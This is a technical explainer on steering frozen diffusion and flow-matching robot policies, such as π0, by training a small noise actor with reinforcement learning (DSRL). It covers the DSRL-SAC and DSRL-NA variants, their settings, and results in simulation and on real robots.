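# Steering diffusion and flow robot policies by optimizing their latent noise

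## Robot policies that turn noise into actions

A diffusion or flow-matching policy is a neural network that controls a robot. Each time it runs, it takes in an observation (typically camera images and joint angles) and a vector of random noise, and converts the noise into a short sequence of motor commands. A different noise vector can give a different movement, so noise steering changes the robot's behavior by choosing the noise. The pretrained network, called the base policy, keeps its weights frozen, while a much smaller network, the noise actor, learns by trial and error which noise to feed it. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) developed the method for diffusion policies in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* and called it diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL).

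Every command to a steered robot still comes from the base policy, whose network is frozen. Whether the robot can do anything its human teachers did not demonstrate depends on how the policy turns noise into actions and how the frozen network constrains those actions.

### Learning from demonstrations

Base policies usually come from behavior cloning. A person guides the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Supervised learning then trains a network to output similar commands for similar sensor readings. The method needs no reward signal or trial and error.

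A cloned policy tends to make more mistakes when the robot leaves the recorded situations. If it closes the gripper a centimeter too far to the left and tips the mug, the camera shows a scene that appears in no recording, and the next command is likely to be worse than the last. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, point out that training only on high-quality data does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes, because such data rarely contain any. In a new scene, with an unfamiliar cup or a higher table, the robot may be outside its data from the start.

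This compounding of errors is as old as imitation learning, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates to 1988. In discrete settings, the gap between training error and execution error grows at most with the square of the task's length. But robot commands are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that errors can then grow exponentially with the task's length, even when the physical system is stable. The instability arises in the feedback loop between the physical system and a policy that imitates the expert imperfectly.

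An older remedy, the DAgger algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), has the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches, so the number of mistakes grows only linearly. But that labeling takes expert time in every new setting. Reinforcement learning can use the robot's own successes and failures instead, though it needs a great many of them.

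### Two ways from noise to action

Demonstrators often do the same thing in different ways. In one test task from *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a robot has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. A network that outputs one best guess tends toward the average of the two routes, which matches neither. A policy therefore has to represent a distribution of actions and draw from it, using noise as the source of randomness. The diffusion policy approached from either side about equally often and kept to one side within each attempt. Across 15 tasks, the policy improved on earlier methods by 46.9 percent on average.

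To train such a policy, engineers add Gaussian noise of varying strength to demonstrated actions and have a network predict the noise they added. To act, the robot's computer runs the process backwards. It draws a vector $A^K$ from a standard Gaussian and repeats, for $k = K, \dots, 1$,

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha_k\left(A^{k} - \beta_k\,\varepsilon_\theta(o, A^{k}, k)\right) + \sigma_k\,\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

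Here $o$ is the observation, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the trained network's estimate of the remaining noise, and $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are fixed coefficients. Each round subtracts part of the estimated noise and, if $\sigma_k$ is above zero, adds a little fresh noise $\xi_k$. The last vector, $A^0$, is the action.

Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced, takes a more direct route. Training pairs a noise vector $w$ with a demonstrated action $a$ and draws a straight line between them, $x_t = (1-t)w + ta$. Along that line the velocity is constant, $a - w$. Many such lines pass near any given point, and the network $v_\theta$ learns their average velocity there. To act, the computer starts at the noise and follows the learned velocity field from time 0 to time 1:

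$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v_\theta(o, x_t, t), \qquad x_0 = w, \qquad a = x_1.$$

In practice, a flow policy turns noise into an action in a few finite steps. Black and colleagues use ten steps, each of which adds a tenth of the current velocity to the current vector.

A toy example shows how the noise determines the action. The action is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and the demonstrations are split evenly between the two. Paths in one dimension cannot cross, so by symmetry a perfectly trained flow carries every positive noise value to +1 and every negative one to −1. With Gaussian noise, the robot goes left half the time and right half the time. Supplying only positive noise makes it always go right without changing any of the policy's weights.

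### When the noise fixes the action

Steering a policy through its starting noise works only if that noise determines the outcome. It does in a flow policy, because a smooth velocity field allows only one path from each starting point. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, define a flow as a deterministic and bijective transformation, which means each noise vector corresponds to exactly one result and vice versa.

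Whether the starting noise determines a diffusion policy's action depends on the sampler. The original procedure, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), keeps $\sigma_k$ above zero, which adds new randomness at every step. The same observation and starting vector can therefore produce different actions, so choosing the starting noise gives only partial control. Chi and colleagues describe how the added noise lets a sample move from one group of actions to another during denoising, for example from the left route to the right one.

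Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the later randomness. They showed that one trained network serves a whole family of samplers, which differ in their $\sigma_k$. Setting every $\sigma_k$ to zero gives the DDIM sampler, in which only the starting noise is random. For a fixed observation, DDIM sampling and flow integration both amount to a function

$$a = f(o, w),$$

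the noise-to-action map. Changing over to DDIM requires no retraining, and many robots use it anyway for speed: Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but ran only 10 on their real robots, which brought the delay down to 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Song and colleagues also found that the starting noise determines most of an image's content. Samples from the same noise shared their high-level features even when the number of steps differed, and blending two noise vectors gave sensible intermediate images. A learning algorithm needs this kind of structure because it can hardly search a space where neighboring points are unrelated. These image results don't show whether a given robot policy has an equally orderly noise space.

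### Action chunks and large robot models

The "action" in these formulas is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the policy generates at once. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the policy gets a new observation. If the policy drew commands one at a time, the robot could alternate between the left route and the right. Chunks prevent this, but long ones make the robot slow to react. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks.

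The noise vector has the same shape as the chunk, so the chunk's size also determines the size of the space for noise steering. For a robot arm with seven command values per step, a chunk of 50 steps needs a noise vector of 350 entries.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. One such model, π0, generates actions in chunks of 50 steps. Black and colleagues built it on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text from the web, and added a part with 300 million parameters that generates actions by flow matching. They trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It can fold laundry, clear a table or assemble a box, on robots of several designs, though it needs further training on selected demonstrations for the harder tasks. World-action models generate predicted video as well as actions,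 each from its own noise, so there are two noise vectors to choose.

### Rewards, critics and actors

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using rewards instead of a teacher's examples. After each action, the environment gives a reward, a number that in many robot tasks is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

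A critic is a network that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. An actor is a network that outputs actions, and training shifts it toward actions with high critic values.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) (Haarnoja et al., 2018) trains a critic and an actor together on stored past experience, so each trial on the robot can be used for many updates. The actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. SAC rewards the spread of that distribution (its entropy) as well as the return, which keeps the robot trying alternatives for longer.

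### Two kinds of constraint

A policy that chases reward may drift away from the demonstrations, and there is more than one way to hold it back. The usual yardstick for drift is the KL divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and an old one $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. (For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum.) It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite when $q$ gives weight to something that is impossible under $p$.

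Suppose a base policy goes left around an obstacle 99 times in 100 and right once. A support constraint forbids only actions that the base policy could never produce, so a new policy may go right every time. A density constraint penalizes or limits how far the new policy's action probabilities move from the base policy's. A policy that always goes right is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy, and a limit of half a nat would let a new policy go right in only about 22 percent of attempts. If the base policy never went right, both constraints would rule out going right.

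The toy flow from before shows that a frozen network does not supply a density constraint. If 1 percent of the demonstrations go right, the flow maps the top 1 percent of the noise, values above roughly 2.33, to the rightward action. Gaussian sampling rarely produces such values, but a noise actor that always outputs 3 sends the robot right every time, and the frozen weights don't prevent this. A density constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as a limit on the noise.

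### Why not retrain the policy itself?

Steering is attractive partly because reinforcement learning can't easily update the base policy's own weights. An actor-critic algorithm improves its actor by computing how the critic's value changes with the action, and how the action changes with the actor's weights. This is routine for a network that produces its action in one pass. But a diffusion policy applies the same network ten or a hundred times in a row, so computing the gradient means multiplying a matrix of derivatives for every application. The product can easily become extremely large or shrink to almost zero, and the calculation takes a lot of memory and computation. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite both the numerical instability and the computational demands as reasons not to update the weights.

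Policy-gradient methods, another branch of reinforcement learning, avoid this chain because they need only the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. But a diffusion policy does not provide an explicit probability for its final action. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. With DDPM-style sampling, each step has a Gaussian probability that is easy to calculate, and the reward comes after the last step.

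Earlier researchers had expected this to work poorly because it multiplies the number of decisions per task. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, it trained stably and beat other ways of fine-tuning diffusion policies with reinforcement learning. It was often enough to update a copy of the network that handles only the last few denoising steps. Retraining is therefore possible, though hard, at least for policies of moderate size. For a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, the compute needed for training is still a serious objection. A noise actor needs only the base policy's outputs and can stay small however large the base policy is.

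### Forerunners

Learning in noise space is older than diffusion policies. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a normalizing flow, a network whose layers can each be run exactly in reverse. Despite its name, a normalizing flow needs no velocity field; the noise passes through the layers once. They trained it on 50,000 scripted trajectories in which a simulated arm grasped or moved everyday objects, then had SAC output noise vectors instead of actions. At first the noise came from the same Gaussian as in training, so the robot tended to reach for objects even in its earliest random attempts.

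The new tasks involved objects absent from the data, 48-by-48-pixel images and a reward only for success. SAC alone made no progress on any of them, and SAC starting from a cloned policy made progress on two. The method, called PARROT, solved them all but still needed thousands of trials.

Singh and colleagues chose an invertible network so that the learner could produce any action by choosing the right noise vector. In principle, this removes any support constraint. Yet when they trained the flow only on grasping and then used it to learn pick-and-place tasks, success stayed close to zero. Those tasks require opening the gripper, which the grasping data never showed, and they suspect that this made the movement too hard to discover. They acknowledge that an unseen action can become extremely improbable even though it remains possible. *APC-RL* (2026), a successor, combines several such flows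 and adds an actor that bypasses them to work directly on the robot's actions.

Wagenmaker and colleagues note that diffusion models lack PARROT's guarantee, so it was not obvious that controlling their noise would be enough to steer them. They used diffusion anyway because normalizing flows had performed poorly as robot policies.

Image generation offered some encouragement, since some starting noise vectors there also give better pictures than others. Simsir and Oguz (2026) list several examples in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*. Samuel and colleagues in 2023 used the noise space of a pretrained model to generate rare concepts, and Eyring and colleagues in 2024 optimized the initial noise of one-step generators against a reward. In 2025 Eyring and colleagues trained an auxiliary network to predict helpful changes to the noise, which avoids a new search for every picture and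 closely resembles a noise actor. A picture is finished once the model has generated it, but a robot's choice of noise affects what its cameras show next, and the reward may arrive only after hundreds of further commands. Credit for a success then has to be divided among many earlier choices. Reinforcement learning has tools for this that the image methods had not needed.

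## The basic procedure: reinforcement learning on the noise

DSRL applies those tools to robot policies by treating the noise, instead of the motor command, as the action. Wagenmaker and colleagues released the method in June 2025 and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that September. DSRL counts the frozen base policy as part of the environment, along with physical objects such as a table or mug, so training the noise actor is otherwise an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

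### The noise as the action

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of the next situation, a distribution $p_0$ of starting situations, a reward $r(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

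DSRL keeps the situations, the starting distribution and the discount factor. The actions become noise vectors with $d$ entries, $\mathcal{W} = \mathbb{R}^d$, and the transitions and rewards now go through the noise-to-action map $f$:

$$P^{\mathcal{W}}(s' \mid s, w) = P(s' \mid s, f(s, w)), \qquad r^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w) = r(s, f(s, w)).$$

The situation $s$ includes the observation that the base policy needs. To find out what a noise vector does, the computer feeds it to the base policy and the robot executes the resulting action. Freezing the base policy's weights helps because, if they changed during training, the same noise vector in the same situation would produce a different action later, and stored experience would go out of date.

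Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on this new problem. In the notes to their code for *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning (DSRL)*, Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend wrapping the robot's environment so that it accepts a noise vector, runs the base policy and executes the resulting action. The learning algorithm then runs unchanged. A diffusion policy has to use DDIM sampling, which adds no fresh noise. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of what can go wrong with a random sampler. If the sampler produces a certain action a quarter of the time whatever the starting noise, no choice of noise can change those odds.

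Changing the action space matters most at the start of training. Random noise vectors make an arm do roughly what it was shown in the demonstrations, while random motor commands just make it twitch. On a task with a toy mushroom, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared the first nine training episodes of DSRL with those of RLPD, an algorithm that learns motor commands directly with the help of earlier data. RLPD's movements were effectively random. With DSRL, the arm tried to pick up the mushroom in nearly every episode, so the algorithm could learn something useful even from failed attempts.

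### Why forward passes are enough

An actor-critic method that trained the base policy's weights $\theta$ directly would need the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, f_\theta(s, w)) = \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s, a),$$

and the first factor runs back through every denoising step. DSRL trains only the noise actor. If $\phi$ stands for the actor's weights and $w_\phi(s)$ for its output, the gradient is

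$$\nabla_\phi\, Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w_\phi(s)) = \left(\frac{\partial w_\phi}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w).$$

The base policy doesn't appear in it, but influences it through the critic $Q^{\mathcal{W}}$, which has learned how the choice of noise affects the return. Training therefore only requires running the base policy forwards, from noise to action, without access to its weights or intermediate denoising steps.

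A company could therefore let customers steer a proprietary policy over an API without handing over the model, as long as the API accepts a noise vector from the customer instead of drawing the noise itself.

Wagenmaker and colleagues used a similar setup to steer π0 on a real robot. The model ran on a remote server, while the noise actor and critics trained on a local graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Full retraining of π0 takes at least 70 gigabytes, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, takes 22.5. The noise actor also received a vector of 2,048 features from inside π0's vision-language model, so π0 was not strictly a black box. In the simulated π0 experiments, the actor and critic processed images with their own small encoders.

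Training is also fast. Lu and colleagues found that the weight updates after each round of data collection took about 10 seconds with soft actor-critic on the noise, compared with 210 seconds for retraining the part of the VLA that generates actions. Both times are averages over two VLAs.

### DSRL-SAC: soft actor-critic on the noise

The simpler variant, DSRL-SAC, applies soft actor-critic to the new decision problem. It uses a noise actor $\pi_\phi(w \mid s)$, two critics $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that estimate the value of a noise vector, and a slowly changing copy of each critic, $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$. A run goes as follows.

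1. Run the base policy with ordinary Gaussian noise for a number of episodes, and store every transition $(s, w, r, s')$ in a replay buffer.
2. In the current situation $s$, draw $w$ from the noise actor, compute $a = f(s, w)$, execute $a$, and store the new transition.
3. Take a random batch from the buffer. For each transition, draw a noise vector $w'$ from the actor in the next situation $s'$ and compute the target
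$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s', w') - \alpha \ln \pi_\phi(w' \mid s')\right).$$
If the episode ended with this transition, the target is simply $r$.
4. Change each critic's weights to reduce $(Q_i(s, w) - y)^2$.
5. Draw fresh noise from the actor in the stored situations, and change the actor's weights to reduce $\alpha \ln \pi_\phi(w \mid s) - \min_i Q_i(s, w)$.
6. Move the copies $\bar{Q}_i$ a small step toward the current critics, and adjust $\alpha$.
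7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new batches, usually 20 times or more, then go back to step 2.

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates helps prevent overestimation. The actor is trained to choose noise with a high estimated value, so it tends to choose noise whose value a critic overestimates, and two critics are less likely to overestimate the same noise. The term with the logarithm is SAC's entropy reward. SAC automatically adjusts the term's weight, the temperature $\alpha$, to keep the actor's entropy near a chosen target.

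After the first episodes, only step 2 uses the base policy. The updates use only stored noise vectors and rewards.

With action chunks, one transition covers everything the robot executes before it chooses new noise. The reward $r$ is the sum of the rewards within the chunk, and the algorithm ignores the camera images in between. The discount factor applies once per chunk. If an episode lasts 300 steps and the robot executes four steps at a time, the noise actor makes 75 decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end is then worth about 0.47 at the beginning, whereas discounting at every step would reduce it to about 0.05. Longer chunks make it easier to trace a late success back to an early choice, but the noise actor can't correct anything until the chunk is over.

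### DSRL-NA: many noises, one action

DSRL-SAC learns the value of noise vectors without using information about which actions the base policy maps them to. In the toy flow from the previous section, every positive number sends the robot right, so 0.3 and 1.9 have the same value. After a success with 0.3, a critic on noise learns about 0.3 and, if its network generalizes well, about nearby numbers. But anyone with access to the base policy can check, without moving the robot, that 1.9 gives the same action.

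Wagenmaker and colleagues call this noise aliasing. A flow is one-to-one in principle, so two different noise vectors never give exactly the same action, but their actions can be so close that the difference doesn't affect the task. This should happen most where the demonstrators all did nearly the same thing, because the policy must map the whole Gaussian to a narrow range of actions.

The noise-aliased variant, DSRL-NA, makes use of this with two kinds of critic. One, $Q^{\mathcal{A}}(s, a)$, judges real actions and learns from transitions of the form $(s, a, r, s')$. Each update minimizes

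$$\left(Q^{\mathcal{A}}(s, a) - r - \gamma\, \bar{Q}^{\mathcal{A}}(s', a')\right)^2, \qquad a' = f(s', w'), \quad w' \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s').$$

This is the standard critic update, except that the noise actor chooses the noise and the base policy turns it into the next action $a'$. $Q^{\mathcal{A}}$ therefore estimates the return of the steered robot.

The other critic, $Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w)$, judges noise and learns by copying the first, a process known as distillation. For stored situations $s$, the computer draws noise from a standard Gaussian, runs it through the base policy, and minimizes

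$$\left(Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w) - Q^{\mathcal{A}}(s, f(s, w))\right)^2, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The method can generate any number of these training pairs without running the robot. All noise vectors that lead to the same action get the same target, even those the robot has never tried.

The last update trains the noise actor to maximize $Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, w_\phi(s))$. In practice, Wagenmaker and colleagues add the same entropy term as in SAC. They use the second critic, $Q^{\mathcal{W}}$, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through all the denoising steps, as it would if they trained the actor on $Q^{\mathcal{A}}(s, f(s, w_\phi(s)))$.

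On Square, a simulated Robomimic benchmark task in which an arm must fit a square nut over a peg, DSRL-SAC needed about twice as many samples as DSRL-NA. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Wagenmaker and colleagues searched over settings for DSRL-SAC and reported the best ones. The gap was smaller on a second task, Can, so DSRL-NA may not halve the number of samples needed on every robot.

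### Learning from old data

DSRL-NA can also use data that the noise actor did not produce. A recorded human demonstration contains situations, actions and perhaps rewards, but no noise vectors, because a person moved the arm. DSRL-SAC can't store such a transition without first working out which noise would have produced the action. DSRL-NA can use the recording as it is, because $Q^{\mathcal{A}}$ needs only the action and the distillation step supplies the noise. Filling the replay buffer with Robomimic's human demonstrations before online training roughly halved the number of trials DSRL-NA needed on Can and Square.

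DSRL-NA can also learn from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. Ordinary actor-critic methods often fail here because the critic overestimates the value of an action that is absent from the data, the actor switches to it, and no trial corrects the mistake. Offline algorithms usually add a penalty for straying from the data. DSRL-NA evaluates $Q^{\mathcal{A}}$ only on recorded actions and actions from the base policy. If the base policy learned from the same dataset, its actions should resemble the recorded ones, and Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that this makes a separate penalty unnecessary.

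Their argument assumes noise similar to what the base policy was trained on. They still limited the size of the noise, choosing the bound separately for each offline task and using it to control how conservative the method is. So both the frozen policy and the noise bound restrained the method in these experiments.

### One decision and one update in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The robot uses the toy flow, in which positive noise sends it right and negative noise sends it left. A box blocks the left route. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99.

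In situation $s$, the noise actor outputs a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8, and the computer draws $w = 0.9$. The base policy turns this into $a = 0.98$, close to the demonstrated +1, and the robot moves right. It hasn't reached the goal, so the reward is 0, and the camera shows a new situation $s'$. DSRL-SAC stores $(s, 0.9, 0, s')$, while DSRL-NA stores $(s, 0.98, 0, s')$.

For a DSRL-SAC update, the actor draws new noise in $s'$, say $w' = 0.4$, with a log density of −1.0. The two critic copies value it at 0.62 and 0.58. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the target is

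$$y = 0 + 0.99 \times (0.58 + 0.05 \times 1.0) \approx 0.62.$$

If a critic's current estimate for noise 0.9 in situation $s$ is 0.40, it is 0.22 too low, and one gradient step might raise it to 0.41. If the critics' estimates increase with the noise near the values the actor draws, the actor's update then raises its mean, perhaps from 0.20 to 0.21, and left turns become slightly rarer.

DSRL-NA also draws $w' = 0.4$, but it passes the noise through the base policy to get the action $a' = 0.97$. If the copy of the action critic values that action at 0.60, the target for $Q^{\mathcal{A}}(s, 0.98)$ is $0.99 \times 0.60 \approx 0.59$, leaving out the entropy term. For the distillation, suppose the noises drawn from the Gaussian are 1.7 and −0.6. The base policy turns them into the actions 0.99 and −0.98. $Q^{\mathcal{A}}$ values these actions at 0.45 and 0.05, and those values become the targets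 for $Q^{\mathcal{W}}$. The noise critic therefore learns to give a noise of 1.7 a much higher value than a noise of −0.6, even though the robot has never tried 1.7.

A real update does this for 256 stored transitions at once. The noise is also longer, because an arm with seven command values per step and chunks of four steps needs 28 numbers instead of one.

### Choosing between the variants

DSRL-NA needs less robot time than DSRL-SAC but more computing time. On Square, each round of updates uses 20 batches of 256 next actions for $Q^{\mathcal{A}}$ and at least 10 batches of 256 sampled actions for $Q^{\mathcal{W}}$. Generating these actions takes at least 7,680 runs of the base policy, with eight denoising steps each, whereas DSRL-SAC's updates require none. This is practical for a small policy in simulation, but π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to generate a single chunk on a consumer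 graphics card, according to *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026).

Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend DSRL-NA in general and DSRL-SAC where speed is critical. But they used DSRL-SAC, the less sample-efficient variant, for every experiment on a physical robot and for all the π0 experiments. The twofold gain in sample efficiency therefore comes from small policies in simulation.

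### Settings that work

Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings, and a plain SAC implementation with default values isn't quite DSRL. The batch size of 256 and the learning rate of 0.0003 in the Robomimic experiments are the defaults in Stable-Baselines3, the software library on which DSRL's code builds. But that library takes one gradient step per update, and Wagenmaker and colleagues took at least 20. Their main settings for four experiments were:

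| Setting | Square, simulated | WidowX arm, pick-and-place | π0, simulated LIBERO task | π0, real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | DSRL-NA | DSRL-SAC | DSRL-SAC | DSRL-SAC |
| Robot steps per decision | 4 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Layers × width of actor and critics | 3 × 2,048 | 3 × 1,024 | 3 × 128 | 3 × 1,024 |
| Gradient steps per update | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Number of critics | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
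| Discount per decision | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Taking many gradient steps makes sense when computation is easier to get than robot trials. The Robomimic experiments ran four copies of the simulation in parallel, so each round of updates followed four new transitions, while the WidowX arm had a round after every second step. Lu and colleagues tested the number of updates separately with their own version of SAC on noise, using the small model SmolVLA and π0.5, the successor to π0. Doubling the number gave a large improvement, and doubling it again gave a smaller one.

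Training so often on so little data can make a critic's estimates diverge. Layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard mean and spread, helps prevent this. Wagenmaker and colleagues apply it to every layer but the last in both the actor and the critics. They also report that larger networks generally worked better, but the best DSRL-SAC run on Square used a width of only 128. RLinf's *DSRL*, a separate implementation for π0, also uses three layers of width 128 and has about 500,000 trainable parameters in total, compared with 3.3 billion parameters in π0.

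The reward can be very simple. In the Robomimic, Franka cube and WidowX experiments, it was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, though a person or an automated check still had to judge success, such as whether the mushroom was on the cloth. For π0 in simulation, the robot received −1 at every step until it succeeded and 0 when it did, and RLinf uses the same scheme. Using −1 per step may encourage exploration because a new critic's estimates start near zero, above the returns the robot has received so far, so untried noise is initially rated higher than noise the robot has tried.

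With such sparse rewards, if none of the opening episodes with ordinary noise succeeds, the critic has only failures to train on and can't distinguish good noise from bad. Wagenmaker and colleagues collected 10 episodes before training on the single-task Franka arm and 20 on the WidowX. The Franka's base policy succeeded in 2 of 10 test attempts. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 11 percent. If a base policy succeeded only once in 20 attempts on average, there would still be a 36 percent chance that all of 20 opening episodes failed.

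Zhu and colleagues took more care with this stage. In one simulated task, they reduced the spread of the noise used during it, which put more successes in the buffer. On their real robots, they trained the actor and critics on the data from this stage for 24,000 steps before using the actor to choose noise.

Lu and colleagues trained one actor on ten tasks at once, balancing the batches across tasks and drawing half of each batch from successful episodes. With SmolVLA, the best success rate fell from 93.4 to 85.2 percent without the balance between successes and failures, and to 80.6 percent without the balance across tasks. The actor's output layers start at zero, which makes its initial noise distribution a standard Gaussian, so training begins from the base policy's behavior. For testing, they used the mean of the actor's distribution instead of sampling from it.

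The remaining setting is the noise bound $b_{\mathcal{W}}$, which keeps every entry of the noise between $-b_{\mathcal{W}}$ and $b_{\mathcal{W}}$. The code notes suggest starting at about 1.5 and tuning it together with the number of gradient steps.

### One noise vector for fifty steps

π0 generates 50 steps at a time with 32 numbers per step, so its noise vector has 1,600 entries. An arm may need only seven of the 32 numbers, but the noise has all of them. SAC would have to explore a space of 1,600 dimensions with a few dozen real episodes, and Wagenmaker and colleagues found it hard to train the actor and critic on the full noise.

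Their solution was to have the actor choose a single vector $u$ of 32 numbers and use it for every step in the chunk:

$$w = (u, u, \dots, u), \qquad u \in \mathbb{R}^{32}.$$

The critic also receives $u$ rather than the full noise vector, so the learning problem has 32 dimensions, while π0 still receives all 1,600 numbers. π0 converts the whole chunk together, so it can give each of the 50 steps a different command even when the noise is the same for every step.

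The repetition made training more stable and efficient, and it left enough freedom to improve π0 on the tasks Wagenmaker et al. tried. Lu et al. and Zhu et al. both adopted it, including for π0.5. This is good evidence that the trick is practical, though it isn't guaranteed to work for every policy.

Repeating the noise also greatly limits what the actor can choose. The repeated vectors fill a 32-dimensional subspace of the noise space, and the actor can't move in the other 1,568 directions. Suppose one noise vector gives a good approach to the cup and another gives a good grasp. An actor that outputs the full noise could try the first vector's early entries with the second vector's late ones. With repeated noise, the robot can combine the two movements only if some single $u$ produces both.

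Repeated noise also differs from the noise used to train π0, which was independent at each step. In ordinary noise, the average of the first of the 32 numbers over the 50 steps has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. If the actor sets that number to 1 throughout, the average is 1, seven standard deviations from zero. This difference may not show up in the vector's length. When $u$ has the typical length for 32 Gaussian numbers, $\sqrt{32}$, the repeated vector has length $\sqrt{50 \times 32} = 40$, which is also typical for 1,600 independent Gaussian numbers. π0 evidently works with repeated noise, but checking the noise's length would not have shown whether it could.

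Repetition is one way to confine the actor to a small subspace of the noise space. *LoRN* (2026), short for low-rank noise steering, uses a fixed low-dimensional subspace, and the actor chooses a few coefficients that specify a direction within it. On policies that output only actions, its final success was about the same as DSRL's, and it generally did better early in training. Because the actor's output stays small however long the noise vector is, the method can also be used on the much larger video noise of world-action models.

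### When the robot can't wait

The procedure so far assumes that the robot stands still while the base policy computes. With a large model, these pauses make the movement jerky and can spoil tasks that need quick reactions. Many systems therefore compute the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. But then the noise actor chooses noise for a situation that will have changed by the time the robot executes the new chunk. The outcome also depends on commands already under way, which are not in the actor's input, so that input is no longer a Markov state.

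Zhu and colleagues, who include two of DSRL's developers, restore most of the missing information with a method called ARLI. It adds the commands in progress to the noise actor's input. It also gives the noise actor a newer camera image. π0 uses no noise until it has processed the images and language, which takes about two thirds of its computing time, so the noise actor can run after that stage.

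On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the base policy succeeded about 40 percent of the time. ARLI came close to 100 percent on all three after 100 to 125 episodes. In the same number of episodes, plain DSRL struggled to reach 80 percent on two of the tasks, both when the robot paused for each computation and when it kept moving. Throughout, the base policy still worked from the older image, and only the choice of noise could respond to what had changed since.

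## What steering has achieved in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, DSRL has improved diffusion policies with far fewer trials than earlier reinforcement learning methods. On real robots, it has turned several weak policies into mostly successful ones within about 40 to 150 attempts. Results are more mixed on long tasks and when speed matters as well as success.

### Online learning in simulation

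Wagenmaker and colleagues tested online learning on seven tasks, with five random seeds each. Four came from Robomimic: Can, Square, the easier Lift and a two-armed task called Transport. The other three came from OpenAI Gym, where simple simulated bodies learn to hop, walk or run.

DSRL came close to the best possible performance on every task and needed at least 5 to 10 times fewer samples than the five methods it was compared with. Two of these, DIPO and QSM, train a diffusion policy from scratch, which is harder. The other three start from the same base policy as DSRL. One of them, Ren and colleagues' DPPO, treats each denoising step as a decision. DPPO discards its experience after a few updates, while DSRL keeps everything in a replay buffer, so part of DSRL's lead over DPPO probably comes from reusing data. But DSRL also outperformed the remaining two, IDQL and DQL, which reuse data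 as well.

Wagenmaker and colleagues chose DSRL's settings for each task but took the other methods' settings from Ren and colleagues, which may have helped DSRL somewhat. DSRL also needs few samples only in a relative sense. On Transport, the simulated robot took 320,000 steps with ordinary noise before training began, far more than anyone would want to run on a real arm.

*Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) introduces a competing method and compares it with DSRL on Lift, Can and Square. DSRL reached about 90 percent on Can, compared with about 99 percent for the new method, and nearly caught up on Lift. The new method's main advantage was faster learning.

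Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on π0 with a task from LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. The robot had to put a package of cream cheese in a tray. π0's developers had fine-tuned the public model on 1,693 demonstrations of 40 other LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded at this one about 20 percent of the time. DSRL raised the success rate to about 100 percent after roughly 10,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. It also improved π0 on a task in which two arms pass a cube between them. Two methods that post-process π0's actions, RESIP and V-GPS, did not significantly improve its performance on either task.

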